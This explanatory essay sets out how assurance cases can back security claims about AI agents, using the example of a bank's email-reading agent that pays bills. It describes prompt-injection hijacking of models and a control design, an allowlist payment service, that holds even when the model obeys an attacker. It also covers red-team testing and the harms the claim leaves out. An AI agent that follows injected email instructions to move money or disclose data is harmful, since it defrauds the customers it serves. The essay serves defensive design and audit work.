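An assurance case is a written argument that links a claim to its evidence. With it, a customer can see which test reports matter, and the reports alone don't show that. The author breaks the main claim into smaller ones, gives the evidence for each and states the assumptions. If a piece of evidence later proves wrong, the reader can see which claims depended on it. When the claim is about safety, engineers usually call the document a safety case. At level 2, auditors would verify most or all of a developer's safety case.

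Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that safety cases for frontier AI usually rest on arguments about inability, control or alignment. Inability means that the model can't do the harmful thing, control means that something else would prevent the harm even if the model could do it, and alignment means that the model is unlikely to try. For an agent that reads email, the alignment argument is weak, since contestants hijacked every model they attacked. Inability and control are more promising, because the agent's designer decides which tools it has and what safeguards surround them.

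Short arguments are easier to trust. If a claim depends on four smaller claims and a reviewer has 1% doubt about each, the overall doubt is at most 4%. With 20 smaller claims, it could be as high as 20%.

### A bank's claim about payments

Suppose a bank has an AI agent that reads customers' email, answers questions and pays bills on request. The bank claims that no incoming email can make the agent pay a stranger.

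The bank has to define its terms before anyone can check this claim. An email includes its attachments, any older messages it quotes and any web page the agent opens from it. A stranger is anyone whose account number the customer hasn't approved in the bank's app. The definition must use account numbers rather than names, because a criminal can pose as the customer's builder and say the builder has changed banks.

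The bank puts ordinary software, called a payment service, between the agent and the money. The service keeps each customer's list of approved accounts and refuses to pay any other account, whatever the agent asks. The agent can't change the list. The assurance case then has four parts:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Source of the evidence | Who checks it | Valid while | Cancelled by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
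| The agent can move money only through the payment service | A list of the agent's tools and permissions; attempts to get around the service | Design and testing | The bank's security staff and an outside red team | The tools and permissions stay the same | A new tool or permission |
| The service refuses every account that isn't on the list | A review or proof of the code; a large batch of hostile requests | Design and testing | An independent code reviewer | The service's code stays the same | New code, or a newly found flaw in the old code |
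| No email can add an account to the list | A diagram of every way to change the list; attacks on each one | Design and testing | An outside red team | Customers approve accounts only in the app | A new way to approve accounts or reset a login |
| The running system is the one examined | Fingerprints of the software and settings; records of changes | The bank's records, which a certificate could confirm | An accredited certifier or the regulator | The fingerprints match | A change that nobody has reviewed |

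The design is the reason to believe a claim that begins with "no incoming email". The service checks the account number and never reads the email, so it doesn't matter how persuasive the email is. Testing alone couldn't support such a claim, because nobody can try every email.

Testing shows whether the bank built what it designed. The testers can replace the model with a program that sends the payment service any request they choose, so they don't have to fool the model first. If the service refuses all of 100,000 random requests to pay unapproved accounts, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.003% on the failure rate for such requests. An attacker wouldn't choose requests at random, so the testers should also try unusual ones, such as two payments at the same instant or an account number in a strange format. They should also send hostile emails to the complete system, in case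 somebody left an old connection to the bank's payment network in place.

A certificate could show people outside the bank that a competent, independent body had examined this version and these settings, and that the bank controls who can change them. This is valuable because most customers will never read the code. But the certifier must examine the payment service itself, because a certificate for the way the bank manages AI would not cover the list of approved accounts.

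The same event can affect this bank very differently from a bank that relies on its model to refuse suspicious payments:

| Event | Bank with the payment service | Bank that relies on the model |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the model | The claim stands, because it never depended on the model | All test results expire |
| The bank adds a tool that updates customers' phone numbers | The claim lapses until someone checks whether a thief could receive the app's login codes | All test results expire |
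| Someone publishes a new prompt injection | The claim stands, because the design assumes that attackers can fool the model | The claim lapses until the bank has tested the attack |
| Someone finds a flaw in the payment service or similar software | The claim lapses until the bank has fixed and retested it | The tests of the model still stand, but payments may be at risk |

If an email leads to even one payment to a stranger, the claim is false, however many tests the system has passed. The bank should commit to announcing any such payment.

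This design also makes the claim easier to check. The argument holds even if the model obeys the attacker completely, so the reviewer doesn't need the model's weights, a multi-year audit of its developer or proof of which model is running. The drawback is that customers must now open the app before they can pay a new plumber by email.

The claim also doesn't cover other harms. An email might still make the agent reveal a customer's balance, pay the electricity company ten times, or pass on a convincing message asking the customer to approve a thief's account. The bank needs a separate claim for each of these, and some would have to rely on test results because no simple design prevents them. The bank should publish these exclusions beside the claim, because a customer who read only that the agent was "secure against email attacks" would expect more protection than the evidence supports.

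### Cost, secrecy and paperwork

A small company that sells email agents may not be able to afford a $300,000 audit. But if it sells the same agent to 200 banks, even a $600,000 audit costs $3,000 per bank, and no bank has to pay for its own. A narrow claim reduces the cost further, because the reviewer can concentrate on a small piece of ordinary software. Brundage and colleagues also accept lower levels of assurance where a mistake would do less damage. Cost is a stronger objection to levels 3 and 4, which only the largest developers could afford and which require experts who are in short supply.

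Developers also have good reasons for secrecy. An auditor with a copy of the weights is another target for thieves, and one who works for several developers could carry ideas from one to another. But Partnership on AI, a non-profit group, finds that assessors often have trouble getting the access and documents they need. Brundage and colleagues suggest methods that companies already use in mergers, such as examining sensitive material on the owner's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. The developer could then publish a summary, with the auditor's statement that it is fair. If the developer refused access without a good reason, the auditor would assume the worst and say so in the report.

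Secrecy also protects against attackers less than developers may hope, as the experiments on published defences showed. The bank could publish the design of its payment service without helping thieves much, because the list protects the service even if attackers know about it.

The most serious objection is that companies will produce documents instead of security. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria taken from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" an important step or would take it "as appropriate", which are vague promises that are hard to enforce. The scores measure only what the companies wrote, so a company's actual work might be better or worse than its score. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company that copied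 the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so much of the vagueness is avoidable.

Compulsory audits can have the same fault. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behaviour much. The organisation warns that badly designed outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public.

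Documents do less harm if each statement in them could turn out to be false. A test could disprove "the service refuses every account that isn't on the list", but not "we take appropriate measures against fraudulent payments". Auditors should also choose their own tests and write down what would count as a failure before they start, so that neither they nor the company can adjust the standard afterwards. A regulator could then pick one claim from the bank's assurance case, arrive without warning and ask the bank to show that the claim is still true on the live system, for instance by having the agent try to pay one pound to an unapproved account.
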